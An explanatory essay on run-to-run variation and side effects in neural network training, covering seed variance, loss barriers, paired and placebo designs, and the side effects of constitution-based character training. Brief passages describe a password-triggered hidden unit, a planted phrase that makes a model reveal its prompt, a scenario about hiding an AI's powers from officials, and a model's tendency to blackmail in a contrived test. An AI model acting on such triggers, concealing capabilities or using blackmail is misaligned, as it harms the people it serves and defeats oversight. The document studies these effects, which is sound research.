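If small differences only grow exponentially, starting with a smaller one delays the separation. But Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that specifying the starting weights more precisely may bring almost no benefit. They studied which final state a network reaches from each set of starting weights. In an arrangement they call riddled, every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere.

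The first network examined had two hidden units and four weights. For two starting points at most ε apart in each weight, the probability of different outcomes was proportional to about ε^0.08. Halving that probability therefore required starting points about 5,800 times closer together.

They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, an image classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with half the labels corrupted. They varied the initial difference over ten orders of magnitude, and the finished networks still disagreed on about 2.9 per cent of inputs on average, even with deterministic arithmetic. They report the same general pattern without the corrupted labels. However, they could verify the theoretical conditions for riddling only in the two-unit model. The larger networks' results are consistent with riddling, but other explanations remain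 possible.

Smaller learning rates made the outcomes reproducible, but in most configurations they made the networks perform worse. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which the learning rate that brought networks to 90 per cent accuracy fastest was close to the one at which nearly every starting point became sensitive to small changes.

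Changing the learning rate can have erratic effects. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025), the size of a small image classifier's final weights changed smoothly as the learning rate rose, until the rate entered a chaotic range where slightly different rates gave unpredictably different weights. If a researcher compares two rates in that range, the difference they measure may be specific to those two values rather than a general effect of raising the rate.

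### What the distance between weights can show

Kwok and colleagues compared their finished networks in four ways. The simplest is weight distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. A small network shows why this can be misleading. Let its output be

f(x) = 3 × max(0, x) + 1 × max(0, −x)

Each of the two hidden units multiplies the input by an input weight, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies what remains by an output weight. The network outputs the sum of the two results. The first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 3, and the second has an input weight of −1 and an output weight of 1. Listing the input weights and then the output weights gives (1, −1, 3, 1). Swapping the hidden units gives (−1, 1, 1, 3). Each of the four weights has changed by 2, so the weight distance is √16 = 4. Both networks compute the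 same function because the order of the terms in the sum doesn't matter. For example, both output 6 for x = 2 and 2 for x = −2. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which compute the same function.

The second measure is the loss barrier, which Kwok and colleagues define as the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1, where θ and θ′ are the two sets of final weights. It shows how much worse a mixture of the two networks is than one would expect from their separate losses. A low barrier means that the straight line between the networks has no large rise in loss, even if the networks are far apart. In the ResNet-50 fine-tuning experiments, weight distances of about 38 to 71 came with barriers of 0.00 to 0.01.

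Two networks can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them. Averaging the two versions of the small network gives (0, 0, 2, 2), which outputs 0 for every input, so there is a barrier even though both versions compute the same function. Networks that behave differently can also have a barrier of zero, because the barrier depends on the average loss over a dataset. One network's extra mistakes on some examples can cancel out the other's mistakes elsewhere, and the networks may differ on inputs outside the dataset.

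To account for swapped units, Kwok and colleagues also measured the barrier after permutation alignment, in which an algorithm reorders one network's hidden units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. In the small example, this would reduce both the weight distance and the barrier to zero. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, alignment didn't lower the barriers. They take this as evidence that the networks had come to compute different functions, but acknowledge that a better algorithm might find an ordering theirs missed. They mostly leave out the weight distance after alignment because alignment generally reduces it only slightly.

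Like reordering, rescaling weights can preserve a network's function. Doubling the first unit's input weight and halving its output weight leaves the small network's output unchanged, since 1.5 × max(0, 2x) equals 3 × max(0, x). Permutation alignment does not undo such rescaling.

The fourth measure, representational similarity, compares activations instead of weights. Kwok and colleagues ran both networks on the same 1,000 examples and recorded the activations near the end of each. For each network, they calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of examples, then compared the two sets of similarities. The result, called angular CKA, is an angle that is 0 when the two patterns match and π/2 when they are unrelated. Reordering the hidden units does not change the angle.

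Angular CKA generally increased with the loss barrier, but it was above zero even for networks with no barrier between them. It can miss a difference in behaviour that appears on only a few inputs or arises after the layer being compared. A large angle also does not show which behaviour differs, or whether any answer has changed.

Among the ResNet-20 models, pairs with a larger weight distance reliably had larger barriers, but among the fine-tuned MultiBERT language models, weight distance and barrier size had little or no relationship. A large difference in weights is therefore little evidence that two fine-tuned language models behave differently.

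Two models with a small weight distance between them can still behave differently. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 100 when a prompt contains a certain password and 0 otherwise, and its output weight is 0. Changing that weight to 0.1 creates a weight distance of only 0.1, but it adds 10 to an output whenever the password appears, which could be enough to change the answer. The two models give identical outputs on every prompt without the password.

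## Separating the effect of the change from run-to-run variation

Suppose the developer in the constitution example trains only one model under each constitution, and the two models' rates of admitting ignorance differ by 12 points. That gap combines the average effect of the new principle with random variation in both runs. The developer can't separate the two, because one run per constitution doesn't show how much models trained under the same constitution differ.

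In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared datasets and training schedules using one run of each. They then took a model with 36 billion weights, about 4 billion of them used for any one token, and trained it three times in the same configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

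The usual error bar, about 3.4 points either way, covers only the choice of test questions, so it did not reflect the variation between runs. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a similar case. With one seed, training a 7-billion-weight model on more examples seemed to lower its error score steadily from 0.049 to 0.035, and for one of the increases in data, the interval for the change in score, calculated over the test items, excluded zero. With three new seeds, the average score stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at all four dataset sizes.

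### The error in a paired difference

Suppose the developer trains n pairs of models, with one model under each constitution in every pair and the same seed for both. Let σA and σB be the standard deviations of some property across seeds in the two arms, and let ρ be the correlation between the two results that share a seed. The variance of the average difference is

(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) / n

and its square root is the standard error. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives this for simulations that involve learning, and *FlowCred* (2026) applies the same formula to candidate prompts for a video generator. If both standard deviations are 2 percentage points, the standard error is

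- √(8/1) = 2.83 points for one pair with no correlation
- √(8/5) = 1.26 points for five pairs with no correlation
- √(4/5) = 0.89 points for five pairs with a correlation of 0.5.

A 12-point effect is more than four times the largest of these figures. A single pair could therefore be good evidence that the principle made the model admit ignorance more often, but only if the developer already knew from other runs that σ was about 2.

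The specificity claim needs far more runs because it requires evidence that other effects are absent or very small. With five pairs, the developer has to estimate the spread from five differences, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, or about 2.5 points at a standard error of 0.89. Even if the measured average arithmetic score did not change, the new principle could still have lowered the true average by 2 points. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 18 pairs, or 36 training runs.

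Kirouane and Petrocheilos made a similar calculation for their own experiments, where the standard deviation was 4.4 points. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, they would have needed about 11 seeds per arm, and for an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could not run that many in either case. These numbers are rough, because three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

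The run-to-run variation, σ, also differs between properties. Across the same three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers without the requested final line was 10 per cent with one seed, 41 per cent with another and 3 per cent with the third. So a developer who finds that refusals hardly vary between runs cannot infer from this how much flattery varies.

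### Why a shared seed may not help

Pairing worked very well in Sharma's experiment, which simulated an economy of 100 households where a government learned its tax policy with or without a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one of the government's objectives, the paired analysis put the change in an index of wealth inequality between −0.052 and −0.027. Treating the same runs as unpaired gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government settled on, and that adding a basic income rarely changed the regime.

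In neural network training, the shared seed may lose most of its influence by the end. This happened in Summers and Dinneen's networks after a one-bit change, and a new constitution disturbs training much more. Two models trained with seed 1 under different constitutions may therefore be no more alike than models trained with seeds 1 and 2, in which case ρ is close to zero.

Changing an input can also shift the random numbers that later steps receive, as adding a document does. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) shows this in simulations of births and maternal deaths. Runs with the same seed were less alike when a preventive treatment reached 90 per cent of its target group than when it reached 10 per cent. Keeping the random numbers matched restored much of the correlation between runs.

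The seed setting sometimes controls less than researchers assume. In the experiments for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), it set the starting weights but wasn't passed to the program that shuffled the data. All three runs in each group therefore used the examples in the same order, so the reported spread didn't include variation due to order.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using five seeds in each of several arms. The measured preference rose by an average of 0.73 in the arm meant to strengthen a grammatical preference and 0.03 in the control arm. The scores for each seed imply a correlation of about 0.55 between these two arms, which lowers the standard error of their difference from 0.035 to 0.027. But with only five pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to almost 1.

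The developer does not need to know ρ, because the standard deviation of the five differences, divided by √5, gives a standard error that already reflects any correlation. If there is no correlation, pairing loses a little precision, because five differences give a rougher estimate of the spread than ten separate results. A negative correlation would make the paired comparison noisier than an unpaired one.

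### How much language models differ between seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained 45 language models to measure the effect of the seed. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and nine new seeds for each. With the five existing models in the same family, this made ten runs per size. The seed determined both the starting weights and the batches. Since the program shuffled the documents before packing them, it also determined which texts shared a window.

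Models trained with different seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On a test with four options that models choose equally often, this means that two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions.

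Two runs were clear outliers in accuracy, both at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in the loss during training. Of the 45 possible pairs of models at that size, 17 include at least one of these runs. A researcher who trained one model per arm and got such a pair could easily have mistaken a failed run for an effect of the changed input.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of these runs at each size gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

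KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

where the sum covers every possible next token s. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to the tokens that p favours. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Starting from the second model instead gives 0.51, so the order matters.

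Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this divergence over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases. Until about step 16, every model gave nearly equal probability to all tokens. Between steps 16 and 256, the models became much more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they started to use context. After that, they slowly became more similar again. Their predictions improved throughout, so models can diverge while each becomes more accurate.

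In the last phase, larger models became similar faster, and the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. This gives some reason to expect less variation in larger models, though the largest tested had only 410 million weights. Models with different seeds were most similar on common tokens and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training. A side effect involving an unusual subject will therefore be harder to distinguish from chance.

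Researchers repeat runs of larger models less often because of the cost. *SPICE* (2026) reports one seed per configuration for this reason and cites several other pretraining studies that do the same. It also cites models with 134 million weights whose loss had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across seeds. Such small variation is reassuring when comparing losses, but Fehlauer and colleagues' second and third phases show that loss is a poor indicator of whether two models behave alike.

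*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models with 3 billion weights trained with and without a preliminary stage on synthetic data, using three seeds per arm and taking the difference within each seed. For each category of downstream task, the effect had the same sign with all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the score of the arm without the extra stage varied by 1.6 points between seeds. A single pair of runs would have shown the direction of the effect on downstream tasks, but could have shown either a gain or a loss on grammar.

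Repeating only the last stage of training underestimates run-to-run variation. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.2, 67.7 and 67.2 per cent for three seeds of a final training stage, each starting from the same partly trained model, and notes that these figures don't measure variation in the full process. In the constitution example, training five models on one set of rewritten answers would similarly leave out variation in the helper model's rewriting.

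### Whether the variation is harmless

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models can score nearly the same on a standard test and still generalise very differently. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier.

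On new examples of the kind used in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then gave the models a test designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on shared words will wrongly predict that it does. On sentences of this type, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Their scores were fairly consistent on most other sentence types in the test.

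*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers divided the 100 models by whether a barrier in the loss surface separated them, and got essentially the same groups as when they divided the models by whether they used the shortcut.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most variation between ordinary training runs is harmless. He trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test pictures in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so runs that scored well on one set of pictures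 had almost no advantage on new ones.

His explanation is that each network gets some borderline pictures right and others wrong, almost independently. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify picture i, and there are n pictures, independent errors produce a variance of

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

in test accuracy. For the 64-pass runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of what he observed. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would vary by only 0.033 points.

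Jordan's conclusion holds for average accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, when training is stable and long enough. He found large exceptions outside those conditions. After only four passes through the training data, the corresponding figure was 0.52 points. When he fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on another language task, it was 0.21 points for the smaller version of the model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. For models trained on ImageNet, it was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

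McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT, so their results fit Jordan's. Both found consistent accuracy on familiar data, and the wide differences appeared on a test that departed from it. The training examples did little to favour grammar over shared words, so chance could determine which the models used. Jordan's result therefore gives little reassurance about side effects, which mostly involve behaviour that the fine-tuning data did not directly address, such as how a model trained on everyday prompts responds to a request for dangerous information.

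Independent errors on individual questions also do not explain the spread in the Greek models' scores. On a simple accuracy test with 1,000 questions, such errors can produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. This limit is only approximate here because Kirouane and Petrocheilos's score averages three subjects, but the lowest standard deviation compatible with their three runs was 2.3 points. The low-scoring run also omitted the requested final line in 41 per cent of its answers, which users would notice.

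### Placebo arms

Repeating runs shows how much models differ by chance, but not which part of a changed input caused an effect. To find that out, the developer can add a placebo arm, which goes through the same procedure without the ingredient being tested. If that ingredient is a constitution's moral content, the placebo arm could use a neutral constitution, with principles such as "the assistant reads a message before replying" and "the assistant answers when asked a question." The helper model would still rewrite answers to the same prompts, and the developer would use the same number of examples.

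Suppose the original chat model refuses 5 per cent of requests, a version fine-tuned on ordinary answers refuses 7 per cent, one with a neutral constitution 9 per cent, and one with the real constitution 10 per cent. Fine-tuning of any kind then accounts for 2 points of the increase, the rewriting procedure for 2, and the constitution's values for only 1. Without the two intermediate models, the developer could wrongly attribute all 5 points to the values. To test the effect of one added principle, the developer could similarly train a comparison model with an empty principle of the same length in its place.

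The design of *Context Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why such an arm is useful. It fine-tuned 11 models on corrupted data to see how far bad behaviour spread in each. All 11 had already been through constitution-style training in a particular character. If these models resist the corrupted data better than an ordinary chat model, the reason may be their character, or it may be that any earlier fine-tuning makes a model harder to change.

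Other control arms change the form of the material but keep its subject. The University of Oxford describes a study that added constitutional documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The presence of the documents appeared to matter more than their structure. Comparing one constitution with no constitution could not have separated the effect of presence from the effect of structure.

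Kirouane and Petrocheilos twice compared a change with a random version of it. Models trained on 15,607 examples selected for the quality of their reasoning scored 69.5 per cent, while models trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0, so the selection made almost no difference. Later, they used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of the model's answers and training makes similar answers more likely. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent, but stayed about the same in a control with random rewards. This is good evidence that the content of the rewards, rather than the extra training, caused the improvement.

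A placebo constitution always has some effect on the model. For instance, telling an assistant to read messages carefully may make its answers longer. The placebo also needs runs with several seeds, because subtracting the result of a single placebo run adds that run's random variation to the comparison.

### Adjusting for luck with training logs

Training programs record quantities such as the loss at regular intervals, and these logs sometimes reveal early that a run is going unusually well or badly. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, used them to remove some of the variation between runs. If Y is a run's final score and X a statistic from its log, the adjusted score is

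Y − θ(X − μ)

where μ is the average of X in that arm and θ is the slope that best predicts the score from the statistic. For example, let θ be −5. If a run's early loss is 0.1 above the average for its arm, the adjustment adds 0.5 points to its score, because such runs tend to finish lower. With an ideal slope, the variance falls by the square of the correlation between X and Y.

Huang calculated the adjustment separately in each arm because a new constitution might raise the early loss as well as change the final behaviour. An adjustment calculated for both arms together could then remove part of the effect the developer wants to measure. For the same reason, Huang used the logs only to calculate the width of the confidence interval and left the measured difference unchanged.

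Huang trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, with 50 runs for each combination, and chose in advance to use the loss on held-out images a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per arm, this narrowed the interval modestly, by 1.9 to 8.8 per cent, in eight of nine comparisons. The largest reduction is about what 20 per cent more runs would give. With ten runs per arm, the interval widened in all nine comparisons, because ten runs are too few to estimate the slope well.

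Having a program search hundreds of log statistics for the one most closely correlated with the score increased the variance in six of the nine combinations. A developer with five fine-tuning runs per constitution would therefore do better to train more models than to adjust the results.

### Several experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten pretraining experiments in a single training run to reduce the compute needed. They retrained an open model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8 per cent of the data, then repeated this at three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights. One experiment added facts about fictional entities, another added test questions with their answers, and a third planted a phrase that made the model reveal its prompt. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies, and their results all supported the same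 general conclusions as the originals.

Some experiments don't need a second model for comparison. In one, the model scored about one percentage point higher on test questions that appeared four times in its training data than on clean questions, and 19 points higher on those that appeared 144 times. Both sets of questions were answered by a model with the same training, so a generally good or bad run would affect both scores and largely cancel out. This method works for effects confined to particular questions or facts, but it can't measure a change in the model's general honesty because there is no unaffected part to use as a control.

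Running the ten experiments together is valid only if they don't interfere with each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk call them independent if the outcome of each has the same probability distribution whether it runs alone or with any combination of the others. This is close to a specificity claim, since it requires that each experiment's data not affect the outcomes of the other nine.

They tested it before the main run by training a partly trained model for a few more steps, with about 1 per cent of the data replaced by material from a single experiment, and then measuring the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment's material. In the resulting table, entry (i, j) gives the effect of experiment i's data on outcome j, so the diagonal contains the intended effects and the other entries are side effects. A final row gives the effects of adding all the material together.

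To check that the method could detect interference, the researchers applied it to common benchmarks, where they expected some. Training on the answers to one set of school science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference in their own experiments, although the method did not suit the one on verbatim memorisation. The model from the full run scored 55.15 per cent on 10,000 unrelated questions, compared with 55.51 per cent for the original model.

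These results are good evidence against large side effects among the measured outcomes, but weaker evidence about small effects or effects that build up only over a full training run. The comparison of 55.15 with 55.51 also involves just one run of each model. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the approach for experiments that change little data and target different behaviours. It would not work for testing two constitutions in the same run, because both would influence every answer.

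## Why one changed input moves several properties

The new principle in the constitution example would probably change more than the rate of admitted ignorance, even if the developer trained fifty models under each constitution to average out chance differences. A language model computes all its answers with the same weights, so training that changes one kind of answer usually changes other kinds too.

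### The side effect of one training step

Suppose both arms start from the weights θ, and their first updates differ by a small amount Δθ. Any property yⱼ of the two models then differs by about

∇yⱼ · Δθ

The gradient ∇yⱼ lists how fast the property changes with each weight. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of Δθ and adds up the results. If neither list is all zeros, the dot product is zero only when the gradient and Δθ are orthogonal, meaning at right angles.

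Take a model with just two weights. The rate of admitted ignorance has the gradient (1, 0) and the refusal rate has the gradient (0.6, 0.8). If the new principle makes the updates differ by Δθ = (0.1, 0), then

- admitted ignorance differs by 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0 = 0.10
- refusals differ by 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06.

A difference of (0.1, −0.075) would have changed admitted ignorance by the same amount without changing refusals, because 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.075 is zero. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model only to reduce the error on its training examples, so if that error doesn't depend on refusals, nothing steers the update toward this difference. Some training methods add a penalty to do so.

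In a standard network, nearly every weight takes part in computing every token, so the gradients of two properties are non-zero for the same weights. Changing one property therefore also changes the other, unless billions of positive and negative terms cancel exactly. A network with separate weights for admitting ignorance and for refusing would avoid this problem, but language models aren't built that way.

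Approximate cancellation would be enough for most purposes, but the argument for expecting it assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/√n, or roughly 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random update would hardly ever damage a model's safety training, but they reject that conclusion for fine-tuning because real updates are not random. Training examples about recipes and about explosives share a language, a chat format and much of their vocabulary, so their gradients can overlap in many ways.

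### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this overlap one step at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their result for the first token of an answer. If the model takes one step on prompt x with target y, its log probabilities for another prompt x′ change by approximately

−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

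where η is the learning rate. G is the error on the training prompt, expressed as the change it calls for in the model's raw scores for each token. K measures how far the same weights control the scores for both prompts, and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log probabilities. Later tokens are harder to analyse because they also depend on the earlier ones.

Suppose a model can give only two replies, "I don't know" or an answer. The training prompt asks for the population of an invented city. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.2, and the target is 1, so the error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an overlap of 1 between this prompt and a simple sum, the step raises the log odds of "I don't know" on the sum by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If its probability on the sum was 0.1, it rises to 0.107. Many such steps could make the model reply "I don't know" to sums it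 can do, unless the training data also contains sums with confident answers.

### Side effects that begin at zero

Even if an update starts out orthogonal to a property's gradient, later updates may not be. Let a be movement in a direction that helps with the fine-tuning task, and b movement in a direction that weakens safety training. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the loss −a − ab, starting from a = b = 0. The gradient at the start has no b component, so the first step, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves only a. But once a is above zero, increasing b also reduces the loss:

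| Step | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.301 | 0.030 |

Early in training, a grows in proportion to time and b in proportion to the square of time. Springer and colleagues also assume that the original model is at a peak of safety, where the gradient of safety is zero. The damage is then proportional to b², and therefore to the fourth power of training time, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16.

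This damage is inevitable, as Springer and colleagues call it, only if the loss has something like the ab term, which links the two directions. They did not measure that link in real models because doing so would take too much computation. They fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets and measured how far the weights moved in directions that safe answers are sensitive to. According to an AI judge, every dataset, including chat summaries and school mathematics problems, made the models at least slightly more harmful. When they trained all the weights, the movement was larger for most of the more damaging datasets. When they trained LoRA adapters, which many constitution experiments use, the movement had no clear relationship to the damage.

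### Eleven models scored on eleven constitutions

Measuring side effects directly requires testing each model on properties it was not trained for. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) does this for 11 constitutions and one base model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The constitutions describe goodness, humour, impulsiveness, lovingness, a mathematical outlook, misalignment, nonchalance, poeticism, remorse, sarcasm and sycophancy. The goodness constitution lists 15 criteria, and the others list 10 each.

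All 11 models come from one public training pipeline. A stronger teacher model first answers prompts while following the constitution, and the original Qwen model answers the same prompts without it. Preference training then makes the teacher's kind of answer more likely. In a second stage, the model writes reflections on itself and holds conversations with itself, and is then fine-tuned on this text. The result is one LoRA adapter per constitution. The main text and appendix differ on whether the scored models had gone through the second stage.

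Scoring each of the 11 models on each of the 11 constitutions gives a matrix of 121 entries, with the 11 intended effects on the diagonal.

The scores come from the EigenBench method (Chang, Piff et al., 2025). The population consists of the 11 trained models, the original Qwen model and three commercial models, all of which both respond and judge. Two models respond to a moral dilemma without seeing the constitution. A third model, which isn't told which models wrote the responses, assesses each response against the constitution and then picks the better one or declares a tie.

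A statistical model then estimates how strongly each judge i favours each model j. It gives every model a short list of numbers vⱼ describing its answers and every judge a list uᵢ describing what that judge values. Ties aside, the probability that judge i prefers j to k is

exp(uᵢ · vⱼ) / [exp(uᵢ · vⱼ) + exp(uᵢ · vₖ)]

These estimates yield a trust matrix T, in which each judge divides one unit of trust among the models. The final scores t satisfy

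tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

so a judge's opinion counts for more if that judge scores well itself. Suppose there are two models. A gives 60 per cent of its trust to itself and 40 per cent to B, while B gives 30 per cent to A and 70 per cent to itself. A simple average would give A 45 per cent, but the equation gives it 3/7, or about 43 per cent, because B has the higher score and therefore more influence. With N models, the last step converts each score to the Elo scale familiar from chess:

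Elo = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N tⱼ)

This gives A about 1473 and B about 1523. The matrix reports each trained model's Elo minus that of the original Qwen model. A gain of 100 points means the judges' weighted trust is about 1.8 times as high. The scale only compares models, so it doesn't measure how often a model does anything harmful.

### What the matrix contains

The constitutions generally had their intended effects. On average, training on a constitution raised the score on that constitution by 156 points, or about 2.5 times the original share of trust. The sycophancy score rose most, by 241 points, and the goodness score least, by 15.

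All ten models trained on something other than goodness scored lower on goodness than the original model, including the one trained to be loving. *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, which left little room for improvement. This fits the geometry described above. Near a peak, almost every direction leads down, so very different constitutions would all lower the score.

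Ten goodness losses out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs. But if ten constitutions with little in common have the same effect, the cause may be the training procedure rather than the constitutions' content. Training on a neutral constitution as a control could separate these explanations. For now, the losses are better evidence about the effects of fine-tuning this model than about the side effects of humour or poetry.

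Most surprisingly, the sarcasm-trained model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained on misalignment. This happened even though nothing in the sarcasm constitution calls for harm. The misalignment-trained model also scored 52 points above the original model on sarcasm.

### How far to trust the scores

The error bars in the matrix come from resampling the judges' decisions 100 times. Because each constitution has only one adapter, they don't include variation between training runs. The 25-point gap between the sarcasm-trained and misalignment-trained models corresponds to about 15 per cent more trust, and a second pair of adapters might well reverse it. The 140-point gain over the original model is harder to attribute to chance, though its margin of error is unknown for the same reason.

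A more serious concern is that some of the 140 points may reflect how literally the judges read irony. In one example, a model running a city's transport system is offered help hiding its growing powers from officials. The sarcasm-trained model pretends to be delighted and describes itself as an "autonomous traffic dictator". The judge rated this answer a very good fit for the misalignment constitution because it encouraged concealment. Most human readers would probably take it as mockery of the idea.

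Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's biases mostly cancel when it rates a model before and after a change. This holds if the biases affect both sets of answers equally. A judge that misreads irony will make few mistakes with the original Qwen model, which rarely uses it, but many with the sarcasm-trained one.

EigenBench also assumes that models that fit a constitution better are better at judging it. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness but less so for plain speaking. For misalignment, the assumption gives the most influence to models that score as misleading and harmful. *Side Effects of Character Training* acknowledges this problem and suggests weighting all judges equally for such constitutions.

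People may not be able to foresee side effects by reading the training data either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict which behaviour each of 64 ordinary-looking datasets would produce. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. An AI model reached 86 per cent on the same datasets, so the data contained clues that people missed.

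An overall score can also miss side effects. In a preliminary test covering seven kinds of misalignment, Kaplan found that harmful fine-tuning had clearly changed two of them but not the combined score. The character-training matrix avoids this problem by giving each trait its own row, but only for the 11 traits it covers.

### Why the same constitution can have different side effects

The gradient ∇yⱼ depends on the weights at the start of the step, so the same training data may have different side effects on another base model. *Context Awareness* tested the same 11 characters on Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen, every character made the model less prone to serious misbehaviour when it was later fine-tuned on bad advice. On Llama, most did the same, but sarcasm training made the misbehaviour much worse.

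A constitution's effects also depend on whether the model is trained on it or given it in a prompt. *Side Effects of Character Training* repeats the matrix by putting each constitution in the original Qwen model's prompt. The mathematical constitution lowered the model's mathematical score by 26 points when used as a prompt, after raising it by 223 through training. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared. Prompting the model to be misaligned raised its goodness score, because the model rejected the instruction and argued for ethical alternatives.

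Side effects can change during a single training run. *Side Effects of Character Training* measured successive checkpoints of the model trained to be loving and found that its scores on other traits kept shifting. Much of the gain in lovingness appeared early in preference training, along with a fall in goodness. A developer who stops training at a different point may therefore get a similar amount of the intended property but different side effects.

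### Changing the model that writes the answers

In the constitution example, a helper model writes the training answers. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tested how much such a helper contributes. They fine-tuned separate copies of the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the training data of an open model, Olmo 3. One copy used the dataset's original answers, which two other open models had written. Each of the others used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

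They chose three unwanted traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after its usual fine-tuning:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The researchers measured it on 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail is how often the model resorts to it in a highly contrived scenario that offers the opportunity.
- Negative emotion is how upset the model sounds, on a scale from 0 to 10, after hearing repeatedly that it is wrong.

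Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when any of the other teachers did. Since the prompts were the same, the answers must have caused the difference. Changing only the teacher thus affected at least two properties with no obvious connection. Negative emotion fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts with the Olmo ones, and after the switch it hardly depended on the teacher.

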